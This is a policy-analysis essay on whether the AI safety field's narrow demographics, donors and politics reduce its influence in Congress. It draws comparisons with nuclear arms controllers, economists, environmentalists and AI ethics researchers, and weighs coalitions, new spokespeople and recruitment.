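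Coxon's resignation had an impact partly because of who was speaking. Coxon gave up shares in Anthropic to speak out, which made it harder to accuse Coxon of selfishness, and a policy adviser told The Wall Street Journal that most politicians had never heard from an AI researcher. But other researchers had made similar sacrifices without causing a panic. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and risked losing most of his wealth to criticise it. Coxon, however, spoke seven weeks after the Hugging Face disclosure, when people had a real incident to connect with the warning.

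Even then, AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters, though its importance had grown as much in one week as in the whole year before, the pollster David Shor found, according to thezvi. A legislator could still ignore it without much risk of losing an election.

### How many votes could a bad image cost?

Nobody seems to have published a survey asking legislators or their aides whether the field's funding or make-up affects how much they trust it. Distrust would matter most among Republicans, because a safety bill would need some of their votes to pass. Even if every Democrat in the new Congress supported the bill, ending debate would take the votes of four Republican senators. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republicans in the House.

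As a hypothetical example, suppose 20 Republican senators are undecided on a bill, and distrust of AI safety groups makes each of them ten percentage points less likely to vote yes. The bill would lose two votes on average. If it needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, that loss would sink it if it would otherwise have had 61, but wouldn't change the outcome if it would have had 50 or 75. A bad image can therefore decide a close vote even if it doesn't affect most of what Congress does.

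The undecided Republicans are also the legislators most likely to take the administration's attacks seriously, because the attacks come from their own party. If the field loses votes this way, it will probably be more because of its politics and donors than because of its members' race, sex or age.

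## Have other homogeneous expert groups been believed?

Nobody can test how a more diverse AI safety field would have affected recent AI policy, but other expert groups have tried to influence governments, and some were even more homogeneous. American nuclear scientists and economists gained a great deal of influence when nearly all of them were white men, so homogeneity doesn't always prevent a group from being believed. It is harder to tell whether these groups would have achieved more if they had been more diverse.

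### Does cohesion help?

Political scientists call such a group an epistemic community. Haas (1992) defined it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project, though they may come from different disciplines and backgrounds.

Haas thinks expert groups gain influence when a government faces an unfamiliar technical problem, such as damage to the ozone layer, and turns to specialists because it may not know what is in its interest. Their explanation of the problem makes some policies look better than others. If they gain posts in government, their influence can outlast the original request for advice. AI safety has followed a similar route. It has fellows in congressional offices, and governments have institutes that test AI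 models.

Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, argues that expert groups are more persuasive when they are more cohesive. She measures cohesion by how members are selected and trained, the frequency and quality of their meetings, and how far they share professional norms and a culture. She says people tend to see experts who present a united view as more legitimate because they take the agreement for a reasoned consensus among those who know best.

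By these measures, AI safety should be quite persuasive, given its selective training and close social ties. Critics say these ties make outsiders distrust the field. If Cross is right, the ties also help its members settle disagreements and make a consistent case to governments.

However, Cross offers this as a hypothesis for others to test. Influence could also cause cohesion, since a group that governments listen to can get money for jobs and conferences. Some successful groups have been quite mixed. Cross describes a network of lawyers, journalists, officials, academics and industry specialists that persuaded governments to include services in world trade talks, even though those governments preferred to protect their own industries.

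Cross also does not say that it helps for experts to be of the same race or sex. A group of men and women from many countries could train together, meet often and share professional norms. Her argument challenges the view that close professional ties harm credibility, but it gives no reason to recruit only young white men.

Cross says that an epistemic community's policy goals must come from its expertise, or it will lose authority with the officials it advises. An official who thinks a donor chose AI safety's goals might therefore discount the field's advice, however well its members work together.

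### An early application to AI

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) used the ideas of Haas and Cross to explain the influence of people who worked on AI between 2013 and 2019. Belfield, a researcher at a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, treated safety researchers, AI ethics researchers and protesting technology workers as one community. This community had helped put autonomous weapons on the agenda of international arms talks and contributed to more than 30 national and international AI strategies.

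Belfield attributed the success of the AI community's activism to a coherent shared culture and to the shortage of people with the community's skills. The shortage makes it harder to tell how much the culture mattered. In 2018, Google announced that it would not renew a Pentagon contract after 3,000 employees signed a letter against it. The executives may have found the letter convincing, or they may have feared losing staff who were hard to replace.

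Belfield expected the community's influence to narrow, but not disappear, as AI became more familiar and more political. AI did become more political, but many members of Congress grew more interested in the community's warnings after the Hugging Face incident. A new crisis can create uncertainty even about a familiar subject.

Belfield also said it was unclear whether the community would stay cohesive. It split between AI safety and AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller found that specialists in each field mostly write papers with others in their own field.

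### Nuclear scientists and the ABM Treaty

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each country to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles. The American scientists and strategists who favoured limiting missile defences reasoned that a country with a good shield might think it could attack first and survive the response. If both countries remained vulnerable, neither would have a reason to start a nuclear war.

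The experts behind this theory were a narrow group. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) lists the 18 original members, all men, of the President's Science Advisory Committee, one of the bodies through which scientists advised the White House on nuclear weapons. Adler also notes that it helped a scientific adviser to have worked in a major wartime laboratory, such as those of the Manhattan Project, or in one of the military's summer studies. Their careers overlapped much as those of AI safety researchers do now.

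Adler argues that this community played a key role in the treaty. Nobody had experienced a war between two nuclear powers, so leaders' expectations depended on theories and models, which these experts supplied. The American government adopted their ideas as a basis for negotiation, and the ideas then spread to the Soviet Union. Warnings about losing control of advanced AI also concern something that has never happened on a large scale, so leaders again have to rely partly on theory.

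The arms controllers were less united than Cross's hypothesis might suggest. Adler describes them as several factions that shared common ground against their rivals. They agreed on enough to support a treaty.

Domestic politics may also explain their success. According to *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020), the backlash against the Vietnam War grew into a revolt against Cold War military spending. In August 1969 funding for President Nixon's missile defence system passed the Senate by a single vote. Nixon doubted that Congress would pay for enough new weapons to match the Soviet build-up, and he needed a foreign policy success. He privately shared many of the treaty critics' doubts, but publicly defended the treaty with the arms controllers' arguments.

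The two explanations are compatible, since the experts may have determined what the treaty said while Vietnam gave Nixon a reason to sign it. The treaty also appealed to people who wanted different things. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that its supporters managed to present it as a step towards disarmament, a source of stability and an advantage for the United States. A senator could vote for it without liking the scientists or accepting their whole theory.

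Their success had limits. Thomas Schelling, one of the leading theorists, complained in 1985 that arms control had failed to restrain the race to build better weapons. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002.

The historian Benjamin Wilson thinks the advisers' shared ties also distorted their advice. In Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), he says they presented themselves as independent but represented powerful institutions, including weapons contractors. In his account, they always argued for more research on better weapons and dismissed disarmament as utopian. In *Strange Stability*, an essay that connects Wilson's book with this year's warnings about AI, Matias (2026) highlights Wilson's phrase for the policy that funded this research, "development without deployment".

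If Wilson is right, these ties harmed the advice but did little damage to the advisers' credibility. But he also says many of the arrangements were hidden from the public. Americans who admired the scientists for restraining the military often didn't know how closely they worked with it. Newspapers have reported on AI safety's donors and private relationships since 2023. The nuclear case is therefore weak evidence of how people react to such ties once they know about them.

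### Economists in government

American and British economists gained similar influence at the end of the Second World War. Cross describes John Ikenberry's study of economists and officials who supported John Maynard Keynes's ideas. They persuaded governments to adopt their goals in the negotiations that led to the Bretton Woods agreement of 1944, which set up a new international monetary system. In 1946 Congress gave economists a permanent place in the White House by creating the three-member Council of Economic Advisers. Every member was a man until 1972, but presidents of both parties kept appointing and consulting them.

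The economists were much less successful when their advice conflicted with popular politics. Haas takes this limit from Ikenberry's study, where experts could agree only on matters "removed from the political whirl". Tariffs are a good example of a politically contested matter. In 1930 more than 1,000 economists asked President Hoover to veto a bill that raised tariffs on thousands of goods, but he signed it. In 2018 more than 1,100 economists signed a letter against President Trump's tariffs, but he still raised them.

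By 2018, many more women were economists than in 1930, although men still outnumbered them, and economists held far more government posts. Neither change was enough to win the argument over tariffs. This doesn't prove that diversity was useless, because Trump had promised voters tariffs and would probably have ignored any group of economists that opposed them.

Economists also have advantages that AI safety researchers lack. They hold posts established by law, and governments publish figures on prices and jobs every month. Cross's review lists respected quantitative data among the conditions that help experts persuade. AI safety researchers can measure how often a model misbehaves in a test, but they have no comparable figures for the chance of a catastrophe. A senator who doubts their warnings may be reacting to that difference rather than to the people giving them.

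### Environmental organisations

Environmental groups are a closer parallel, because they need public support as well as expert authority. *The State of Diversity in Environmental Organizations* (Taylor, 2014) covered 191 American conservation organisations, 74 government agencies and 28 foundations. Ethnic minorities made up about 38 per cent of the American population, but no more than 16 per cent of the staff or board members in any type of institution.

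The lack of diversity was worse at the top. According to Taylor's full figures, 88 per cent of the conservation organisations' paid staff were white, as were 95.4 per cent of their board members. None of the organisations with budgets above $1 million had a president from an ethnic minority, and 90 per cent of their presidents were men. Women had made much more progress than ethnic minorities overall, holding over half of the 1,714 leadership posts Taylor examined across the conservation organisations.

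Taylor attributes part of the racial gap to recruitment through word of mouth and informal networks. Minorities made up 22.5 per cent of interns at the conservation organisations, but only 12.8 per cent of staff hired in the previous three years. AI safety organisations also recruit heavily through people they know. If the same pattern holds there, a more diverse group of trainees won't necessarily lead to more diverse senior staff.

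This lack of diversity did not stop the movement from winning major laws. Congress passed the Clean Air Act in 1970, the Clean Water Act in 1972 and the Endangered Species Act in 1973. The movement was whiter then than in 2014, since Taylor reports that the minority share of staff had grown over time. It also had a great deal of public support, and about 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day in April 1970.

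*Gender and Racial Diversity in Environmental Organizations* (Taylor, 2015) describes a 1990 letter in the New York Times that accused environmental groups of racist hiring. Some leaders denied the charge and said minorities weren't interested in the environment, while some organisations started or expanded diversity programmes. That same year, Congress strengthened the Clean Air Act with large majorities in both parties. The criticism evidently didn't stop lawmakers from supporting the cause, although President George H. W. Bush also supported the bill.

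Taylor told the Los Angeles Times (*Minorities aren't well represented in environmental groups, study says*, 2014) that Black and Hispanic Americans were more likely than others to favour spending money on the environment. The whiteness of environmental organisations had therefore not turned these communities against environmental policy. Perhaps most people never thought about who worked there. Before 2014 environmental nonprofits published almost no figures on the make-up of their staff, according to the University of Michigan's *New research shows a glaring lack of diversity reporting in environmental organizations*.

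But people can support a policy without supporting the organisations that promote it. Taylor found that very few of the groups' 3.2 million members were from minorities, and that the groups seldom worked with minority or low-income organisations. The groups may have missed volunteers, donations and phone calls to Congress from people who already agreed with them. Taylor's report documents who worked for the movement, but doesn't measure how many votes or members the groups lost as a result.

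Later history suggests that party politics mattered more. By 2009 the movement was more diverse than in the 1970s, but Republicans had largely turned against climate regulation. The movement's main climate bill passed the House narrowly and never reached a vote in the Senate.

### AI ethics, the nearest comparison

AI ethics researchers work on the same technology as AI safety researchers and often try to influence the same governments. Many of the best-known AI ethics researchers are women, and several, including Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji, are Black women. A few famous researchers don't reliably represent a whole field, so the two fields may differ less in diversity than these examples suggest. But if diversity greatly increases influence, AI ethics should have had more influence than AI safety.

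Work on AI bias has in some ways won stronger rules than AI safety has. In 2018 Buolamwini and Gebru showed that commercial face-analysis software misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women up to 34.7 per cent of the time, compared with at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. San Francisco banned its own agencies from using facial recognition the next year, and other cities followed. New York City now requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias. AI safety has also won binding rules, such as California's SB 53, but many of them require disclosure without restricting what AI may do.

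The European Union's AI Act of 2024 addresses concerns in both fields. It bans certain uses of AI, such as social scoring, and restricts live facial recognition by the police. It also requires companies with the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks.

AI ethics has therefore probably had more success with binding rules, but its diversity is only one possible reason. Faulty facial recognition and biased hiring software were already harming people, who could describe what had happened to them. Legislators could also build on existing discrimination law. Events also helped. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stopped or paused sales of facial recognition to American police in June 2020, within weeks of George Floyd's murder and more than two years after the study of error rates.

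Diversity didn't protect AI ethics from a change of government either. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, including its sections on discrimination, and in July 2025 he signed an order against "woke AI" in federal agencies. Despite the field's demographic diversity, it looked politically uniform to Republicans, who associated it with the left, much as they now do effective altruism.

### How much can a few cases prove?

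The four groups compared here differ in far more than their make-up. The nuclear scientists advised governments in a military rivalry, the economists held posts created by law, and the environmentalists had millions of members. With so few cases and so many differences, no calculation could isolate the effect of diversity on credibility.

People are also more likely to remember the groups that succeeded. Suppose there had been 90 homogeneous expert groups and ten diverse ones, and that 10 per cent of the homogeneous groups and 30 per cent of the diverse ones gained influence. Nine of the 12 successful groups would then be homogeneous. Someone who read only about those 12 might conclude that homogeneity was no handicap, even though the diverse groups were three times as likely to succeed.

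Race and sex also couldn't explain why presidents in the earlier cases believed one adviser over another. In the 1950s and 1960s, almost everyone who advised an American president on weapons or the economy was a white man, including those whose advice was rejected. A group of young white men may stand out more to a congressional committee in 2026, because the committee's members and staff are more diverse and are used to hearing from women and people of colour.

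Experts of that period also received more deference. Wilson told the Harvard Gazette that the Vietnam War badly damaged Americans' faith in the institutions that claimed to keep them safe. A scientist with a White House title could once count on a respectful hearing that a researcher from an AI nonprofit can't expect today. But Wilson thinks the damage also made people more eager to believe in a scientist working inside the government to restrain it.

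### Technical rules and mass support

The cases are more informative about the kind of influence a narrow group can have. Ronald Krebs, a critic Cross discusses, accepts that experts may dominate seemingly technical decisions, such as those about the effects of pollution, but doubts that they often change leaders' minds on basic political questions. Cross replies that experts often work inside governments, where they can help shape both kinds of decision. The economists' record fits Krebs's view better, since they helped design a monetary system but couldn't stop a popular tariff.

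AI safety organisations want both kinds of decision. A rule on how to test a model for dangerous abilities is mostly technical. A few dozen specialists could write it, and most voters would never ask who they were. A cohesive group with good access to officials may succeed in shaping such a rule even if it is demographically narrow, as long as the officials trust its motives.

A pause in AI development or a treaty with China would affect jobs, investment and military power, so a president would need broad support to agree to either. The arms controllers got their treaty when a large antiwar movement and a divided Senate had made new weapons hard to fund, and the environmentalists got their main laws when millions of people were demanding them. In both cases, the experts didn't have to persuade the whole country through their own credibility, because other people supplied much of the political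 pressure.

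## Would a broader coalition or different messengers help?

AI safety organisations could ally with unions, churches or parents' groups to gain the kind of outside support that helped arms controllers and environmentalists. They could also choose different spokespeople or recruit different people into the field.

Recruiting more diverse staff, choosing new spokespeople and forming alliances would all make the movement look more varied, but they address different problems. Recruitment changes who does the research and runs the organisations, so it might also make the field's conclusions more accurate. A new spokesperson changes only whom the audience sees. An alliance may change neither the researchers nor the spokespeople, but it gives legislators reasons to vote for a bill even if they don't trust AI safety researchers.

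### Why unlikely allies are persuasive

Legislators deciding whether to back an AI safety bill want to know who will be angry if it passes. They learn little about that from an AI safety nonprofit's support, since such groups support most of these bills. A nurses' union, a chamber of commerce and an evangelical association usually disagree with each other. If all three also support the bill, legislators can infer that it has wide appeal and that a yes vote is unlikely to bring trouble from any of them.

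Diverse coalitions are hard to hold together because members have to bargain with one another and risk annoying their own supporters. In *When Diversity Works*, Junk (2019) studied whether the benefits outweigh these drawbacks, using 122 lobbying coalitions on 50 political issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain. Coalitions that combined different interests, such as business associations and campaign groups, were significantly more successful than uniform ones on issues that attracted a lot of lobbying, but did worse on issues that attracted little.

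Junk argues that policymakers worry more about a backlash when many groups are involved, and that members of a diverse coalition try harder to cooperate when they face competition. If this holds for American AI policy, a small group of specialists may do best on a testing standard that few lobbyists notice. A pause in AI development would attract lobbyists from every industry that uses AI, so its supporters would need a broad alliance.

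In the US Congress, most bills die in committee. *Prioritized Interests* (Lorenz, 2017) analysed 4,757 bills from 2005 to 2014 on which organisations had taken public positions. For each bill, Lorenz counted the industries and causes in support and subtracted the number opposed. When this difference was about 18 higher, a bill was about nine percentage points more likely to be considered in committee. Campaign contributions from the interests on each side made almost no difference.

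Having more supporters didn't help much either. Lorenz's main estimates imply that if supporters already outnumber opponents, adding an organisation from a new industry or cause raises the odds of consideration by about 2 per cent, while adding one from an industry or cause already represented lowers them by about 1 per cent. That penalty is uncertain because the model includes three overlapping measures of how many groups are lobbying. Still, a first farmers' association would probably help much more than a twentieth AI safety nonprofit.

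Diversity mattered far less than the sponsor's position. Compared with a minority-party sponsor who wasn't on the relevant committee, a majority-party sponsor who was on it had an advantage equivalent to about 76 extra industries and causes. Lorenz concludes that lobbying mostly helps decide which of the well-placed members' bills get attention. Lorenz measured only whether a committee considered a bill, and a bill that gets that far may still be well short of 60 votes in the Senate.

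In LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, Lorenz reports that diverse coalitions had more influence when government was divided between the parties. Fewer bills can pass then, so committee chairs look harder for signs that a bill has a chance. Government will be divided again from January 2027, with a Democratic Congress and a Republican president, as in 2007 and 2008. This could make broad support for an AI safety bill more valuable than in 2025 or 2026, though Lorenz's data cover only three Congresses under divided government.

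Federal agencies also seem to respond to varied support. In *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, Dwidar (2021) examined groups' jointly signed comments on nearly 350 proposed rules. She used plagiarism-detection software to measure how much of each comment's wording appeared in the final rule. Coalitions of different types of organisation, such as a business and a civil liberties group, had more influence than others, but coalitions that combined Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning groups did not.

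Shared wording is an imperfect measure of influence, because a comment may quote the proposed rule. Dwidar told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that she removed such quotations by hand from about 225 comments and got very similar scores. She thinks different types of organisation give officials better information by pooling their knowledge. If she is right, an alliance between the left and the right may do little to impress an official writing a rule, though it could still impress a senator who needs votes from both parties.

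Cohen, Struthers and colleagues found that letters of support from smaller, less politically active groups made a bill more likely to pass committee, particularly when the groups differed from one another. A parents' association that has never lobbied might therefore be a useful ally.

None of these studies proves that diversity causes success. Lorenz cites Robin Phinney's 2017 book on unlikely allies in American social policy, which found that diverse coalitions are more likely to form when an issue is prominent, its consequences are uncertain and the contest is close. Those conditions might help a bill regardless of who supports it. Lorenz controlled for prominence and closeness, but had no good measure of uncertainty.

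Diversity in this research also means variety among organisations. A coalition of a union, a church and a trade association would count as diverse even if young white men ran all three. The findings support looking for allies, but provide no evidence that AI safety organisations would gain influence by hiring more women or people of colour.

### What have alliances achieved on AI?

The clearest success for a broad coalition came in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht's *The Flood* describes the alliance against it as almost impossibly broad, including child safety groups, labour unions and right-wing populists. The alliance was not solely responsible, since governors and state attorneys general from both parties had their own interest in protecting their states' powers. It also only had to block a change in the law, which is easier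 than passing one.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried to show that concern about superintelligence was just as broad. Its Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing it until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. The signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan.

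Nobody seems to have measured whether the statement changed any votes or opinions. Signing takes less effort than lobbying for a bill, so it gives legislators weaker evidence of commitment. When Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced their ban on superintelligence, no equally prominent Republican sponsored it, even though Bannon had signed the statement. The bill also followed the Hugging Face incident, so it would be hard to tell how much the statement contributed even to the left's support.

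Sanders and Bannon both want to slow AI down and distrust the billionaires who are building it. Their agreement is informative because they disagree about so much else, and Bannon's support may reassure Republicans who fear that AI safety is a left-wing cause. But Bannon hasn't persuaded Trump. He and Sanders can also support a slowdown without trusting the AI safety field, although Sanders did meet Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky at MIRI's offices in February 2026, according to Transformer.

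The largest popular campaign is about data centres. Earlier in 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a federal ban on building them until Congress passes further legislation. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reports that they presented it partly as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". In June, more than 500 organisations asked Congress for a moratorium. Their letter, quoted in Common Dreams' *Alarmed by 'Rapid, Largely Unregulated Rise' of AI Data Centers*, was mainly about energy, water, pollution and electricity prices, but also mentioned lost jobs. Many of the signatories the article names are environmental or progressive groups. If Lorenz's results apply, a committee may be less impressed by 500 similar groups than by 50 very different ones.

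In the November 2026 midterms, residents backed new restrictions on data centres or rejected new developments in 44 of the 45 local and state votes with complete counts, according to the Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*. But the centre warns that companies can build elsewhere, and that better algorithms can make AI more capable without new data centres. A safety organisation that joined the campaign against data centres could therefore win nearly every vote without doing much to prevent a loss of control over AI.

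The alliance might still help later if the allies take up the safety field's concerns. Food & Water Watch, the environmental group that organised the June letter, has moved in that direction. *It's Time to Slam the Brakes on Advanced AI* (Schlosberg and Jones, 2026), published on the group's website after the midterms, argued that advances by American companies threaten the economy, democracy and the planet. The summer's incidents may have changed the group's position more than any contact with AI safety organisations did.

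Humans First is trying to build such alliances. Alex McCoy, its head of left coalition, blames lost jobs, surveillance, harm to children and data centres on the same group of unaccountable billionaires and executives. He told Transformer that these subjects will draw people to protests, while rich men in San Francisco talking about extinction won't. That fits the message tests in which jobs came first and existential risk last. But Humans First doesn't appear to have published evidence that its approach has won votes for AI safety policies.

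Opponents of regulation can look for unlikely allies too. In September 2026, AI companies and unions formed a group to work with governments on data centre standards, according to *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026). Unions whose members build data centres have an obvious reason to side with the industry. Lorenz's measure subtracts the variety among a bill's opponents from the variety among its supporters, so a union that joins the industry can cancel out one that joins the safety side.

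### What do allies cost?

Although Leicht thinks AI safety organisations are too similar, he opposes turning AI safety into a popular movement. He told Transformer that the field's strongest assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could ruin both. Leicht argues elsewhere that opponents already dismiss leading scientists as biased because they work so closely with advocacy groups. If those scientists appeared beside protesters who got basic facts wrong, the charge of bias might become easier to believe. Nobody has measured how much credibility the field would lose this way, but the risk matters because expertise is the trait with the best evidence in experiments on messengers.

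Leicht also expects allies to draw attention away from existential risk and to demand bad policy. He wrote in September 2025 that a mass movement would probably end up promoting "untractable or misguided proposals", according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, shares this concern and says the two sides can't agree on the facts about data centres' water use, for example. Such disagreements will make it hard for them to agree on what to ask Congress for.

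A dispute in 2026 shows how allies can limit what the field can accept. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have created a federal version of the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI and given more money to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development, which the industry had long wanted.

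Prominent AI safety groups rejected the draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, ran advertisements against Trahan that ignored the draft's safety measures and attacked its effect on state laws. One advertisement ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht argues that the alliance that defeated the moratorium on state laws could never have accepted this deal, because most of its members care more about state laws on other subjects than about catastrophic risk.

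Leicht liked the draft but admits that it probably wouldn't have passed anyway. The groups that opposed it may also have been right to wait for a better offer, since public concern about AI was growing. Still, his example shows a problem for any serious alliance. A child safety group's support impresses legislators partly because the group could have refused, but that also means it can veto a compromise that an AI safety organisation would have accepted.

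McCoy thinks it would be worse for AI safety groups to avoid this kind of politics. He told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the organised groups that turn up will shape the law. If AI safety groups stay away, he says, their concerns "will be left out". Transformer suggests that existential risk, which the public ranks low, may need the help of other causes to get onto the agenda. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that those causes will crowd it out, although by autumn 2026 loss of control had attracted attention in Congress without a mass movement behind it.

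Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, also favours wider mobilisation. In a 2025 report quoted by Transformer, it described most AI safety advocacy as expert-driven, slow and cut off from public energy. It argued that movements may be well suited to AI because the technology changes quickly and unpredictably. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the report, gives the climate movement as an example. Some climate groups protest, while others work on local campaigns, buy shares in energy companies or try to elect sympathetic candidates. They need little coordination because they share the goal of limiting global warming.

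Opponents of AI have no such common goal. Screenwriters want to protect their jobs, residents want to stop a building, and safety researchers want to prevent a loss of control. Rogers isn't sure these groups could ever agree on one aim, though she suggests regular meetings might help. The climate movement became associated with one party in the United States, and Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause, says the AI movement must avoid this "at all costs". His group accepts people with any worry about AI as long as they support its proposals. This rule protects the group's aims but will exclude allies who want something else.

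The sharpest challenge to Leicht's position comes from the left. *Taking AI Safety Seriously* (Hauser, 2026) argues that people who truly believe AI could end humanity should accept policies they would otherwise dislike, just as patients accept chemotherapy despite the damage it does. On this view, an AI safety organisation that rejects allies because it prefers lighter regulation doesn't take its own warnings seriously.

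Hauser's argument works well against objections based on taste or economic ideology, but it doesn't help much when a policy would fail to reduce the risk. Patients accept chemotherapy because it attacks the cancer, whereas a local ban on data centres may only move the data centres elsewhere. The same reasoning could also justify Leicht's compromise. If extinction is at stake, it might be worth giving up some state laws in return for stronger federal rules on the most dangerous models, even if that angered the allies Hauser wants the field to keep.

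Possible allies have their own conditions for joining a coalition. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of AI companies, complains that prominent warnings about existential risk are often disconnected from people's material lives and that expertise on AI circulates mostly among urban elites. A union with similar views would probably want AI safety groups to campaign on wages before it endorsed a bill on loss of control over AI.

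AI safety advocates can limit these drawbacks by cooperating only where interests overlap. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, suggests preparing for AI-related emergencies, developing technologies that defend against AI misuse, and improving government monitoring of what AI can do. A government that cares mainly about economic growth or national security might want these anyway. Whittlestone warns against using another goal as a pretext for safety measures. If the deception came out, it would confirm the suspicion that the field hides its motives.

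Leicht proposes separate organisations instead of one large alliance. Some could be openly Republican, others could work with unions, and research groups could stay out of campaigning. A union-backed group could then fight for displaced workers without committing the researchers to its demands, and a scandal at one organisation would do less damage to the others. Partisan or specialised groups could also raise money from donors who don't normally fund AI safety. This would address the field's political uniformity and dependence on one funder. But legislators would have to believe the groups were independent, which would be hard if they shared a donor.

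### Different spokespeople

Training new spokespeople is much quicker than building an alliance. Akshyae Singh co-founded the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme that helps content creators explain AI safety on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. Singh told Transformer that the danger isn't hard to grasp and that he can explain it to his parents. People may listen to a creator they already follow talk about a subject they would never have looked up. Experiments that require participants to watch a message can't measure this advantage.

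The fellowship's effect is unknown. View and follower counts would measure its videos' reach, but not whether viewers change their minds or contact a legislator. The programme could test this by having creators publish their AI videos in randomly chosen weeks and surveying their audiences before and after. It would also need to know whether the viewers were new to the subject. At least one fellow, Michaël Trazzi, was already active in the field and organised the San Francisco protest that drew mostly white men.

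Other groups have chosen spokespeople for what they know or have given up, rather than to make the field look different. According to Zvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Palisade Research, a safety nonprofit, released interviews about existential risk with current and former AI company employees. Most were former employees, because companies discourage current ones from talking about it. These speakers may be demographically similar to AI safety researchers, but they are probably more persuasive because they have inside knowledge and sometimes speak against their financial interest.

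The Center for AI Safety tried a messenger from outside the usual circles when it hired John Sherman as its director of public engagement. Sherman, who lives in Baltimore, had spent decades in television and video production. By his own account, he knew nothing about AI until he read Yudkowsky's 2023 article in Time. He wants ordinary people to talk about AI in their own communities, "not strangers from a foreign land speaking a different language".

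The centre parted ways with Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him. Podcast clips had surfaced in which he said that people would be right to go to AI companies' laboratories and "burn them down". The centre said such statements didn't reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut AI down once they learned that companies were risking their lives.

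The centre lost a communications director and had to distance itself publicly from a threat of violence, though nobody has shown that it lost supporters or access to legislators. Yudkowsky, an insider, wrote in the article that led Sherman to get involved that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, so the episode doesn't prove that outsiders are riskier than insiders. Still, an organisation that hires someone for their ability to stir up ordinary people should expect less cautious language than a policy researcher would use, and should check the person's old recordings before hiring them.

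Violent language became riskier after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in April 2026. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server. PauseAI condemned the attack. He didn't speak for the group, but opponents could still connect the two, and this kind of shared risk worries Leicht.

Governments have tried to improve representation by balancing official panels. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. No more than two members may share a nationality or affiliation, and the selection must consider regional and gender balance. Chinasa Okolo has complained that rich countries dominate the discussion, and the panel addresses this better than adding a few new people to a Berkeley nonprofit would.

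A balanced panel may be more credible in countries that had no part in the earlier debate, but no one seems to have tested this by attributing the same finding to the UN panel and to a Western institute. The UN panel's balance didn't reassure the American government, which voted against the panel's appointments in February 2026. The Trump administration opposes international control of AI in general, so different members would probably not have won its vote.

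### Recruitment, tokenism and time

Recruiting different people into AI safety could have a more lasting effect than training spokespeople, because recruits can change the research and eventually run the organisations. But they can't do either if employers hire them mainly for appearances. A former union organiser who speaks at press conferences but has no say in the organisation's priorities is a token, and journalists or opponents may notice. Leicht warns that acting as if the movement were diverse is "rarely effective, and even more rarely believable".

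Recruitment is most clearly more than tokenism when it changes what the organisation does. If the former organiser can persuade colleagues to drop a proposal or study a neglected harm, the organisation has gained a different point of view as well as a different messenger. It will also have some of the disagreements it avoided when its members were more alike. An organisation that wants new people but can't tolerate those disagreements would do better to look for allies, because they can disagree with it without leaving.

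Recruitment is also slow. Women's share of MATS applicants is now 31 per cent, but there were 12 men for every woman among its mentors in winter 2023–24. Suppose women hold 8 per cent of a field's senior posts. Each year 15 per cent of the posts go to new people, 31 per cent of whom are women, and men and women leave at the same rate. After *t* years, women's percentage share of the senior posts will be

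31 − 23 × 0.85^*t*

That comes to about 17 per cent after three years and 21 per cent after five. The change could be faster if the field grows quickly, or slower if, as in the environmental movement, a more diverse group of trainees doesn't lead to equally diverse hiring.

Many people in AI safety expect the most important decisions to come within a few years. An organisation that wants Congress to pass a bill in 2027 can find allies and brief new spokespeople in time, but most of the people it recruits this year will still be junior by then.
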